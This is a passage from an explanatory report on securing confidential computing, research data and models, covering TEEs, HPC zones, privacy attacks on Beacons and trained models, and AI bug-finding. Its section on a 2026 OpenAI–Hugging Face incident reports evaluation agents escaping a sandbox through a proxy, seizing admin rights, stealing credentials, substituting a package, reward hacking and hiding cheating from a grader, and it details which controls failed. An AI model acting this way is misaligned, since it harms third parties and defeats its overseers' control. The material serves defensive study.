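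Particle News reports that AMD plans no fix because physical attacks on the memory bus are outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and that Intel took a similar position. The researchers knew of no real-world attacks. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system.

The chip makers' position is reasonable if the adversary is a remote hacker or another customer, since neither can easily open a server in a guarded building. But the hospital may be using a TEE because it does not trust the cloud provider, which owns the server, controls its operating system and employs the guards. The chip makers' threat model therefore excludes an attack that the provider is especially well placed to carry out. A laboratory that runs its own building, as the draft SL5 standard envisages, can add physical security that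 it controls.

Some attacks use only software and need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents one on AMD's Milan server processors that extracts the secret each chip uses to derive its report-signing key.

Apple includes physical attackers in its threat model. It photographs server components in high resolution before sealing each machine. A relay run by another company hides users' internet addresses, so someone who has tampered with one server cannot easily direct a chosen person's requests to it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident record that Apple maintains of the server hardware at Google. Critical components also need attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key should not be enough to fake it.

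*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking attestation reports to a known data centre. This would stop an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home and uses it to pose as a cloud provider. It would help much less against the provider itself, whose servers are in that data centre.

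## Security of shared research computers and model repositories

A hospital can also train its model on a supercomputer that it shares with universities and companies. It then has to protect its data from the other users and the operator. A supercomputer, or high-performance computing (HPC) system, consists of many computers, called nodes, that work together over a fast network.

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), NIST guide SP 800-223, explains why security methods for office computers often don't suit these systems. Projects from different institutions run side by side, and each may have to follow different security rules. Researchers write and modify their own programs, share them between teams and rarely publish vulnerability records (CVEs) for them. These programs can also depend on a lot of other people's code, as with one data-mining package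 that needs 150 others.

Many researchers care more about speed than security, and they may accept a protection only if it hardly slows their work. To save time, nodes often read and write each other's memory directly, which can bypass the operating system's protections. Some jobs run for weeks, so even installing a patch can be disruptive if it requires a restart.

### One training job in four zones

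Guo and colleagues divide a high-performance computing (HPC) system into four zones. If the hospital's researchers fine-tuned a model on 16 nodes for three days, the job would pass through all four.

A researcher logs in and uploads the annotated notes through the access zone, the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. The main threat here is an outsider who guesses or steals a password, so the guide recommends requiring more than a password to log in. Users who share a login machine may also see each other's commands, so if the researcher puts a patient's name in a file name, someone from another institution might read it.

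The researcher then submits the job to the scheduler, the program that decides when and where each job runs. The scheduler belongs to the management zone, from which administrators control the whole system. It needs extensive rights because it starts jobs for every user, and an intruder who takes it over can use those rights. In some configurations, full control of one node gives full control of all of them. Administrators must pass additional checks to enter the management zone, and ordinary users cannot log in to it.

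Training happens in the computing zone, where the main threat is that data leaks between users of the same hardware. For example, one user's patient notes could stay in a graphics processor's memory, where the next user could read them. The operator can prevent this by resetting the processors and restarting the node between jobs. If that takes ten minutes, it adds about 0.2% to the running time of a three-day job but halves the number of ten-minute jobs a node can run.

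The job saves its weights in the data storage zone, which may hold thousands of terabytes. The storage system relies on each connected computer to check who may read which file, so a rogue computer that connects can control all the files. Giving each user or group its own encryption key keeps their files separate, and even an administrator can't read them without the key. Encrypting the whole file system does not provide this separation. The hospital should also keep its own copy of the data, because HPC centres often don't back up users' files.

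### Controls that slow the machine down

NIST maintains a general catalogue of security controls for government computers. Its version for high-performance computing (HPC), SP 800-234, starts from the catalogue's moderate baseline, a standard set of 287 controls, and adapts 60 of the catalogue's controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, May 2026). The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), sometimes gives different guidance for different zones. For example, the control on leftover data in shared hardware has additional guidance for the computing zone only.

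Malware scanning is one control that can harm performance. Most scanners are designed for a single computer. A scanner that reads 500 megabytes per second would need about 23 days to check one petabyte, and it would compete with running jobs for access to storage. The 2024 guide suggests scanning files when users write them and checking them again in batches when users read them.

Firewalls can also slow large transfers because they inspect traffic. At 100 gigabits per second, a 100-terabyte dataset takes about 2.2 hours to transfer. If a firewall can handle only 10 gigabits per second, the same transfer takes about 22 hours. Many centres therefore put their transfer machines in a "Science DMZ", a separate part of the network that protects large transfers without sending them through an ordinary firewall.

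Guo and colleagues recommend measuring how much each security tool slows the system before deciding whether to use it. They also advise planning security from the start, since tools added later tend to slow the system more.

### How AI data centres differ

In July 2026, NIST published a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, which was open for comment until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson use the same four zones but describe several ways AI data centres differ from research supercomputers.

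| | Research supercomputer | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Simulations and other scientific computing | Training models and answering requests |
| Access | Researchers log in | Customers and outside programs also send requests through an AI gateway |
| Storage | Mainly fast shared file systems | Mainly object storage, which suits huge collections of text, images and video |
| Management | Job scheduling and system monitoring | Also monitoring of prompts, models and data use |

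The AI gateway receives requests and passes them to the right model. An ordinary web service might accept only a patient number and a date, so software can easily reject anything else. A language model accepts long, open-ended text, which makes harmful requests harder to filter. The gateway also has to monitor for distillation.

AI data centres are so large that hardware failures are routine. If a centre has 20,000 AI chips and each fails once every five years on average, about 11 fail every day. A single failure can interrupt a training run that has lasted weeks, so operators regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Checkpoints contain the model's weights, so they need protection too. The scale and speed of these data centres also make it harder to spot an attack in the logs.

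Some companies train one model across several data centres, which creates long-distance connections that attackers can try to intercept. The draft SL5 standard forbids such connections between Weight Enclaves.

The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. A separate effort deals with the buildings, power and cooling.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. It connects national laboratories with companies and universities, so it has to solve the security problems of a shared supercomputer across many organisations. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched it on 24 November and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department must build a platform that combines supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models and tools for automated experiments.

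| Subject | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Vetting | Procedures that ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for people seeking access |
| Data access | Uniform, strict rules for collaborators outside the federal government, including compliance with classification, privacy and export-control requirements |
| Cybersecurity | A platform that meets federal security standards, including those for supply chains, and uniform standards for outside collaborators |
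| Outside datasets | A plan within 120 days for adding them, with protection suited to the risk |

The order does not define what the highest standards of vetting are or set a deadline for the procedures. It requires uniform standards for outside collaborators but only encourages the agencies that contribute data to adopt suitable measures. Other federal security rules still apply to those agencies.

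Uniform standards matter because one member with weak security can put others at risk. If 70 organisations have access and each has a 1% chance per year of having a working login stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51%, assuming the thefts are independent. Strictly limiting what each login can reach would reduce the damage from a theft.

The programme has grown quickly. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) reported in July that more than 15 agencies were taking part. By November, the department had unveiled the platform, and the programme's consortium had grown from about 40 organisations in July to around 70, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. These figures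 don't show how strictly the department vets users.

Funding is less certain. Wilkinson reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The programme's director, Darío Gil, said that preparing existing datasets for AI still requires a huge effort.

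### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began on research computers at OpenAI, which was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether its models could exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI turned off safeguards that normally limit hacking. It ran the AI agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without direct internet access.

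The agents still needed to install software. They got it from a package proxy, a server that downloads software packages from the internet and passes them on to machines without internet access. The proxy, which ran a product called Artifactory, gave the agents an indirect internet connection that OpenAI had meant to restrict to packages.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It describes warning signs that began two months before the intrusion.

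| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave notes on the proxy asking one another for files |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the proxy; an internal team notices disallowed internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the proxy; a monitoring tool raises an alert about related activity |
| 4–7 July | The proxy fails under the agents' traffic; OpenAI takes it offline, blocks the known routes and resumes testing |
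| 8–9 July | Agents regain internet access and exploit another unknown flaw in the proxy |
| 10–11 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and enter the company's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, discovers the connection and announces it |

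The June alert was a missed chance to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced the activity to the agents' improvised message board but decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

After reaching the internet, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might store answers to their test. They uploaded a malicious dataset, which the platform's software processed automatically. This exposed credentials and later let them run commands on Hugging Face's machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator rights in several parts of the system. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's records contain 17,613 actions.

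### What the agents accessed

OpenAI's technical report gives a fuller account than Hugging Face's first disclosure. The agents ran commands on 41 dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained credentials for cloud services, the company's private network and its internal messaging platform. They also copied private data, including files from CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. One of those files came from a user's account.

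Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. The agents changed a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but that change never reached a release. People who had downloaded public models therefore had no known reason to replace them, but Hugging Face advised all users to change their access tokens as a precaution.

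The agents also used accounts on other services. In its July updates, OpenAI counted four such accounts, each on a different service. The agents only read two of the accounts. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, but Modal said its own platform remained secure.

OpenAI's research systems were damaged too. On 19 July, agents based on another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage. They used it to regain administrator rights and then took control of a computing cluster. This activity triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

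### Why the agents went so far

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had more time to reason. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents.

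Training had also rewarded some cheating. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that this sort of cheating had increased over time, as had attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems.

According to the August report, some agents tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader, and they stated this aim openly in their written reasoning. This makes it less plausible that the models did not consider their behaviour cheating, a possibility Fortune (2026) raised in July. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. None of this suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

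### Which controls failed and which held

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| No direct internet access from the sandbox | Failed, because agents could reach the internet through the proxy |
| Rules on outgoing connections | Blocked one agent's direct attempt, but the agent then went through the proxy |
| Credentials for the proxy | Failed, because many agents shared one credential and used it to exchange messages and gain more rights |
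| Monitoring at OpenAI | Detected suspicious activity in June, but staff did not stop the evaluation |
| Repairs after the July outage | Closed the known routes but missed another flaw |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Failed, because an uploaded dataset could make it run commands |
| Hugging Face's limits on individual credentials | Stopped one agent from reading more secrets, but others got further with different credentials |
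| Hugging Face's software release process | No malicious change reached a release |

OpenAI says its normal product safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. This supports using such safeguards in internal tests where possible. But a test of a model's full hacking ability requires turning some of them off, so the sandbox has to contain the model without them.

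The agents also made the proxy save their own software under the name of a trusted CyberGym package, so later requests for that package could have returned the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Checking a trusted signature can reveal such a substitution, as it can with downloaded model files.

The evidence for OpenAI's involvement is strong because the two companies' records match. Hugging Face had already replaced the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and its investigation found the address of OpenAI's proxy. The explanation of why the agents acted as they did depends more on OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings. Willison (2026) called the attack very sophisticated after reading Hugging Face's detailed timeline.

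Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI shut down the research model, removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections from that environment. OpenAI accepted that these restrictions would slow its research.

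## Queries and models built on confidential research data

Research on confidential data is useful only if some results are released, but those results may reveal something about the people in the data. In a trusted research environment (TRE), approved researchers analyse confidential data in a controlled computing environment, and only checked outputs leave. This works well for tables and averages, but less well for search services that answer thousands of questions and for trained models, which may hold traces of individual records.

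### One project from approval to release

Suppose a university team wants to use a hospital's records to predict which heart patients will be readmitted. DARE UK, a British programme that develops infrastructure for research on sensitive data, describes the usual path of such a project in *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022).

1. A committee decides whether the project is in the public interest. The researchers take training and sign a declaration of their responsibilities.
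2. Staff replace the patients' names with codes and give the team only the data it needs. The team works through a remote desktop that has no internet access and does not let anyone copy text out.
3. The team asks to take out a result, and staff check whether it could identify anyone.
4. If it passes, the team can publish it.

Checkers know what to look for in a table. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues) gives the example of a table showing that a single female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. Her neighbours could recognise her, so a checker would hide that cell or merge it with others. The coefficients of an ordinary regression need little checking because each one summarises many people.

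A trained model resembles a regression but can have millions of coefficients, stored in a file that nobody can read. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, also store training records in the file because they make predictions by comparing new patients with old ones. Others store no records but fit unusual patients so closely that their predictions reveal information about those patients. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 environments, 14 of them in the UK. None of the 20 had mature procedures for checking models.

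### What a yes-or-no search can reveal

A genomic Beacon is a search service that helps researchers find useful DNA datasets without seeing the data. A researcher asks whether anyone in a dataset has a particular variant, such as the letter A at a given position on chromosome 3, and the Beacon answers yes or no. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which created the service, considered the risk to participants acceptable.

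In 2015, Shringarpure and Bustamante showed that someone who already has a person's genome can find out whether that person is in a dataset by repeatedly querying its Beacon, a service that reports whether the dataset contains a given genetic variant. For a Beacon with 1,000 people, 5,000 queries were enough. According to ADLM's *Privacy Risks in Genome Sharing Network*, the attack could also identify a person's relatives and still worked when the DNA data contained errors.

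The attack compares two hypotheses, that the target is in the dataset and that the target is not. Suppose the target has a rare variant that makes up 0.01% of the copies of that position in the population. Each person has two copies, so a Beacon with 1,000 people holds 2,000. If the target is in the dataset, the answer must be yes, apart from errors. If not, the probability of a yes is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2000 ≈ 18%.

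Three yes answers about independent variants of this kind would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time (0.18³). A yes answer about a common variant reveals almost nothing, because someone else in the dataset is nearly certain to have it.

Shringarpure and Bustamante's attacker did not know how common each variant was and only counted the yes answers. Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues, in *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks*, made the attack much more efficient by looking up the frequencies in public databases and asking about the rarest variants first. On a Beacon of about 250 Europeans, three queries identified every participant tested when the attacker used European frequencies. With East Asian frequencies, which fitted the dataset poorly, the attacker needed 36. At the 5% false positive rate used for both results, the attacker would also have wrongly flagged about 1 in 20 people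 who were not in the dataset.

Some Beacons cover people with one condition, such as autism. An attacker who has the target's genome and finds that the target is in such a Beacon learns the target's diagnosis, but nothing new about their DNA.

### Hidden variants, noise and budgets

Raisaro and colleagues tested the defence of answering yes only if at least two people have the variant. No participant could then be identified in their test, but the Beacon gave false answers about 40% of the variants in its dataset. These were the rarest variants, which are often the most useful in research. A variation hides only a random portion of the variants found in only one person. This preserves more of the Beacon's usefulness but leaves some of the revealing answers in place.

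A query budget limits how much each user can learn about each participant. *The Portuguese Beacon* (Oliveira, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working Beacon to use one. For each participant, the system multiplies the chance probabilities of the yes answers that involve them and keeps the product from falling below a threshold p. If p is 0.1, the system allows the first yes in the example above, which has a probability of 0.18. A second would lower the product to 0.18² ≈ 0.03, so the system leaves that participant out of the second search. If nobody else has the variant, the user gets a false no.

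In simulated attacks with p = 0.1, attackers averaged 20 successful queries before the system hid their target. The budget also affects honest researchers, especially in small datasets. Oliveira and colleagues simulated researchers who asked about random variants until they got an altered answer.

| People in the dataset | Average number of correct answers first | Researchers whose first answer was altered |
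|---|---|---|
| 2,504 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 8.3 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 32.5 | 0% |

Five answers may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether to apply for access. The budget applies only to users who would otherwise have no access to the dataset, so even a limited search helps them.

The main weakness is collusion. With p = 0.5, five users who know the threshold can split the queries among themselves and reach 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%, which is strong evidence that the target is present. The Portuguese Beacon keeps its value of p secret so that colluding users cannot tell a true no from an altered one. Protection against groups depends on that secret and on each person having only one account, so it is less certain than protection against a single attacker.

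Later attacks need less knowledge about the target. Some infer answers without querying for them, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (Saleem, Cicek and Sav, 2025) used such correlations to reconstruct the participants' genomes without having anyone's genome beforehand. For a Beacon with 50 people and 1,000 variants, the reconstruction had an F1 score of 70%, against 45% for a simpler method that ignored the correlations. The risk was greater when the Beacon also reported how common each variant was. Fifty people is a very small dataset, and many of the reconstructed variants were wrong. But a budget designed to prevent membership tests does not directly stop this attack, because queries about common variants use almost none of it.

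### Membership inference against models

An attacker can also use a trained model to find out whether a person's record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. A readmission model may predict the outcome with 99% confidence for a patient it was trained on and with only 80% confidence for a similar patient it has never seen. An attacker who has a patient's record can enter it and look for unusually high confidence. To learn what counts as unusual, the attacker trains imitations of the model, called shadow models, on data they control.

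Three numbers describe how well the attack works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags. The attacker's advantage is TPR − FPR, which is zero for random guessing.

Suppose two attacks each examine 1,000 patients who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not.

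| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 550 | 101 |
| Non-members flagged | 450 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Advantage | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Flags that are correct | 55% | 99% |

Attack A is hardly better than a coin toss for any given patient, while attack B exposes 101 patients almost with certainty. Yet the two look equally weak when judged by accuracy and advantage. The difference between them is even larger when members are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, about 1% of the people attack A flags would be members, compared with half of those attack B flags. A useful test therefore measures the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 1%.

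LiRA, an attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, is designed for this kind of certainty. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with a given patient's record and some without, and checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to the real model's. This is a likelihood-ratio test, like the one used against Beacons.

### The limit from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, which also limits membership inference. Differentially private training usually satisfies a slightly weaker form, in which a second parameter, δ (delta), allows a small additional difference in probability.

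Consider all the finished models that would lead the attacker to say "member". The probability that training produces one of them is the attack's TPR if the patient was in the data, and its FPR if not. Differential privacy allows the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second, plus δ, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With ε = 1, δ close to 0 and an FPR of 1%, any attack, including ones not yet invented, can identify at most about 2.7% of members. With ε = 5, the formula gives 148% at the same FPR, which sets no limit, but at an FPR of 0.1% it gives a limit of 15%.

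The limit applies to whatever counts as one record. If a patient's five hospital stays are five separate records, setting ε = 1 for each record protects the patient only as strongly as ε = 5. DARE UK stresses that differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so a checker cannot confirm it by looking at the finished model. It recommends that staff choose the starting value for the procedure's random numbers, since a researcher could otherwise pick it.

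### Training with differential privacy

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in two ways.

1. The software takes a random batch of records and calculates how each record would change the model's weights.
2. It shrinks any change that is larger than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and a patient with a rare syndrome would cause a change of 20, the software reduces it to 1.
3. It adds up the changes, adds random noise and updates the weights.
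4. It repeats this with new batches and keeps track of the total ε and δ.

The limit prevents any one patient from having a large effect on the model, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. Both reduce accuracy, probably most for unusual patients, because the model can learn less from them.

Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD for neural networks in 2016, measured its effect on accuracy in classifying images of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 98.3% without privacy, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. The most accurate private model had a weak formal guarantee, because ε = 8 meaningfully limits membership inference only at false positive rates below about 0.03%.

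Adding noise for privacy can reduce accuracy more on smaller or messier datasets than on digit recognition, an easy task with 60,000 training examples. DARE UK warns that the noise needed for acceptable privacy typically reduces accuracy too much, and advises researchers and staff to decide case by case.

Another option is to train the model on artificial records that resemble the real ones. In *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction*, Fields, Islam and colleagues (2026) tried this on a public student dataset. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.0% even without differential privacy. Generating the artificial records with differential privacy at ε = 1 made every measure worse, and stricter settings made the models unusable. A generator that fits the real data too closely can also reproduce it, so artificial records are not automatically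 safe.

### How environments decide on release

The DARE UK recommendations came from GRAIMATTER, a project that examined how environments should check models. It considered researchers who save confidential data in a model file by accident, researchers who hide data there on purpose, and outsiders who attack the model after its release. The main recommendations cover the whole project:

- Researchers and staff agree on the risks and the type of model before the project starts.
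- Staff set aside some data that the researchers never see, so that they can later compare the model's behaviour on members and non-members.
- Before release, staff read the training code, check the file type and make sure the model file is much smaller than the training data. A file that is nearly as large might contain the whole dataset.
- Staff run simulated attacks and do not rely only on average measures of their success.

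SACRO-ML is a free software package for these checks. It can warn researchers before they spend time and money on training, as Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into groups called leaves, and a common default setting allows a leaf with only one patient. The environment can set a higher minimum, and the software warns anyone who goes below it.

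After a model is trained, SACRO-ML runs LiRA and a worst-case membership attack on it. The worst-case attacker learns from the model's outputs on the real training data and knows which records were members, so it has information an outsider would lack.

The package also tests attribute inference, in which an attacker knows most of a record and uses the model to infer the rest. In one of GRAIMATTER's demonstrations, the attacker knew that a member of parliament was 62, smoked, and had diabetes and asthma. By entering every possible value for the missing facts into the model, the attacker found that the MP was probably overweight with slightly high blood pressure.

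People can use a good model to guess some missing values for anyone, including people outside the training data. SACRO-ML therefore compares the attack's success rate on training records with its success rate on records set aside from training. If the attack correctly fills in a value for 30% of the training records and 20% of the set-aside records, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals something about its training records beyond the general pattern.

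These tests are more informative than reading the file, but they offer less certainty than differential privacy. A model can pass them and still be vulnerable to a different kind of attack. Staff also have to decide how much risk is too much, and Ritchie and colleagues found no agreed line between a safe model and an unsafe one. GRAIMATTER's 2022 literature search found no data breach from a trained model, although models trained on health data were still rare.

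HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* shows how an environment at the University of Dundee applies such advice. Researchers describe their plans in a form at the start. An expert later attacks the finished model with full access to its weights, and HIC can refuse to release the model.

The RELEASE-AI framework, set out in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends this to the whole life of a project, which it divides into six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 statements describes something that a person in a given role, such as researcher or operator, must, should or could do. The framework also sorts projects into risk tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would cause, so a model of hospital parking demand would need less scrutiny than one trained on HIV records.

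A related poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by what they output. For models that store training records, it recommends anonymising the records before training or keeping the model behind a controlled query service. For several other groups, only simulated attacks can estimate the risk.

### Keeping the model or the data inside

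An environment doesn't have to choose between releasing a model and deleting it.

| Arrangement | What leaves | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The model file | Anyone who has the file can attack it for years, and nobody can recall it |
| Query service | Answers | An attacker combines many answers |
| Federated training | Model updates, then the finished model | Updates reveal training records |
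| Remote analysis | Results of approved code | A reviewer misses code or results that reveal records |

A query service keeps the model on a server that controls who may use it and how often. Because users never get the weights, the service can offer a more accurate model than would be safe to release. It can also reject suspicious inputs, such as a hundred versions of one patient's record that differ only in body weight. However, someone has to pay for the server as long as people use the model, and other scientists cannot fully inspect the model. DARE UK considers a secure web service safer than software that limits queries on the user's own computer, since the user could tamper with that software.

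Federated training lets several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. In a group of hospitals, for example, each hospital trains the model on its own patient records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends back an improved model. No patient record leaves a hospital, but the changes are calculated from the records and can reveal them.

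A server that receives a model update can sometimes recover the patient data used to compute it. Suppose a model predicts a risk as a × age + b × BMI + c, where BMI is the body mass index, and a hospital updates it using one patient, aged 62 with a BMI of 31. If the prediction is off by 0.1, the standard update is proportional to 0.1 × 62 = 6.2 for a, 0.1 × 31 = 3.1 for b and 0.1 for c. The server can divide the first two numbers by the third to recover 62 and 31 exactly. Real updates combine many patients and many weights, which makes recovery harder but sometimes still possible.

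Hospitals can reduce this risk by adding noise for differential privacy, or by splitting their updates into shares that are meaningless on their own, so that the server learns only the total. The finished model may still reveal its training data, so DARE UK recommends testing it like any other model.

### NAIRR Secure and a completed project

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and AI tools. NAIRR Secure is its branch for research that needs privacy protection. OpenMined's *One Year In* describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory used NAIRR Secure to develop models that automate cancer reports. The laboratory generated artificial data because US health privacy law restricts the use of real patient records.

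A completed project from the wider NAIRR pilot used remote analysis, in which researchers send their code to the data. Fields and colleagues wanted to predict which students would leave university after their first year. Concordia University Wisconsin provided records of 720 students, 192 of whom had left. Researchers from Concordia, Marquette and Georgetown each built a model.

1. Concordia kept the real records on a server with no direct internet access.
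2. It created mock records with the right columns and plausible values, such as grade averages from 0 to 4, but no statistical connection to real students. It put these on a second server that all three researchers could use.
3. The researchers wrote their code and tested it on the mock records.
4. Concordia reviewed the code for malicious instructions and revealing outputs, then ran it on the real records.
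5. The researchers got back summary results, improved their code and tried again.

The review found that the Georgetown researcher's code was written to return a number for each student, which could have allowed membership inference. Concordia added noise for differential privacy before releasing the numbers. OpenMined's *NAIRR Project on Privacy-Preserving Student Retention Research* presents this as evidence that human review is essential. The case also shows that this protection depends on the reviewer noticing every such request.

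The three models had almost the same average F1 score, from 0.690 to 0.695, and found only 37% to 42% of the students who left. The test data contained about 38 such students, so the best model found about two more than the worst. OpenMined concludes that the procedure did not reduce the models' quality, but the project did not compare them with models built by someone who could explore the real records freely. The results do show that researchers can train working models on records they never see.

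All the records came from one university, so the project did not test whether several institutions could combine their data this way. The work also needed a lot of support at first. The lead researcher's first installation of the software took more than two months, but a later one took two hours. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes a newly approved NAIRR project with Indiana University that will remove identifying details from medical text inside trusted execution environments.

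## Finding software vulnerabilities with AI

The software behind these protections also has flaws, and AI systems now find software flaws in large numbers. By May 2026, one model had reported about 23,000 possible flaws in open-source programs. AI systems have since found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption too. The value of these reports depends on how many are correct, and checking them takes much longer than producing them.

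### Older methods

Suppose a hospital views medical scans with a program that reads each image's width and height from the file, multiplies them to work out how many bytes of memory to reserve, and then copies the image there. The program stores the result in a variable that can only count up to 65,535 before starting again from zero. An image of 300 by 220 pixels, with one byte per pixel, needs 66,000 bytes, but the program reserves only 66,000 − 65,536 = 464 bytes and writes the rest over neighbouring memory. An attacker who controls those bytes may be able to take over the program.

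A human reviewer might find this flaw by reading the code. Reviewers understand what a program is for, but they work slowly and few have the necessary expertise.

Static analysis tools search code for suspicious patterns without running it. One such pattern is a multiplication that determines how much memory to allocate for an image. The tools can cover millions of lines quickly, but they raise many false alarms because they often can't tell whether an earlier check already rejects images that are too large.

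Fuzzing runs the program on many random or randomly altered inputs and records which ones crash it. A crash is evidence of a fault, but random inputs rarely meet precise conditions. If the viewer did the faulty multiplication only when a four-byte field had one particular value, random guesses would trigger it about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) tries. Modern fuzzers do better by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code.

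A test can run a faulty line of code without exposing the flaw. In an image viewer, for example, a faulty multiplication may give the correct result for every small image. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that an AI model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw.

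### How an AI system searches

A language model can review code and also write and run tests. In May, Anthropic published an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes software that helps its Claude models map a program, scan the parts in parallel, sort the findings and write reports. Such a search of the scan viewer might go as follows.

| Step | In the scan viewer | Basis for the result |
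|---|---|---|
| Map the code | List the program's parts and find the one that reads scan files | Mostly fact, since ordinary tools can check it |
| Choose targets | Start with the file reader, because outsiders can send files | The model's judgement |
| Form a hypothesis | A large image could make the size calculation overflow | The model's judgement |
| Run a test | Create a 300 by 220 image and open it in an isolated copy of the program | Hard evidence if the program fails |
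| Confirm | Repeat the test on a fresh copy with a tool that detects writes outside reserved memory | Hard evidence |
| Remove duplicates | Merge this finding with another crash that has the same cause | Judgement, unless one repair stops both crashes |
| Rank severity | Rate the flaw high because an emailed scan could trigger it | The model's judgement |
| Report | Send the developers an explanation and the test file | The developers can repeat the test |

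Testing lets the system make many wrong guesses without wasting developers' time. If 99 of 100 guesses fail their tests, the developers receive only the one correct report. But a failed test does not prove that the code is safe, because the model may have built the wrong file.

Some flaws never cause a crash. If a web page lets a billing clerk open a cardiology note, the program runs normally, and only someone who knows the hospital's rules can tell that this is a flaw. Severity also depends on context. An overflow is dangerous in a viewer that opens files from outside but nearly harmless in one that opens only files it created itself.

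### The AI Cyber Challenge and Big Sleep

The US military research agency DARPA tested this kind of automation in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and systems built by seven finalist teams searched 54 million lines of code without human help. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, compared with 37% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

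Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, they could also count the ones the systems missed. A search of ordinary software can show how many reports are correct, but not how many flaws remain.

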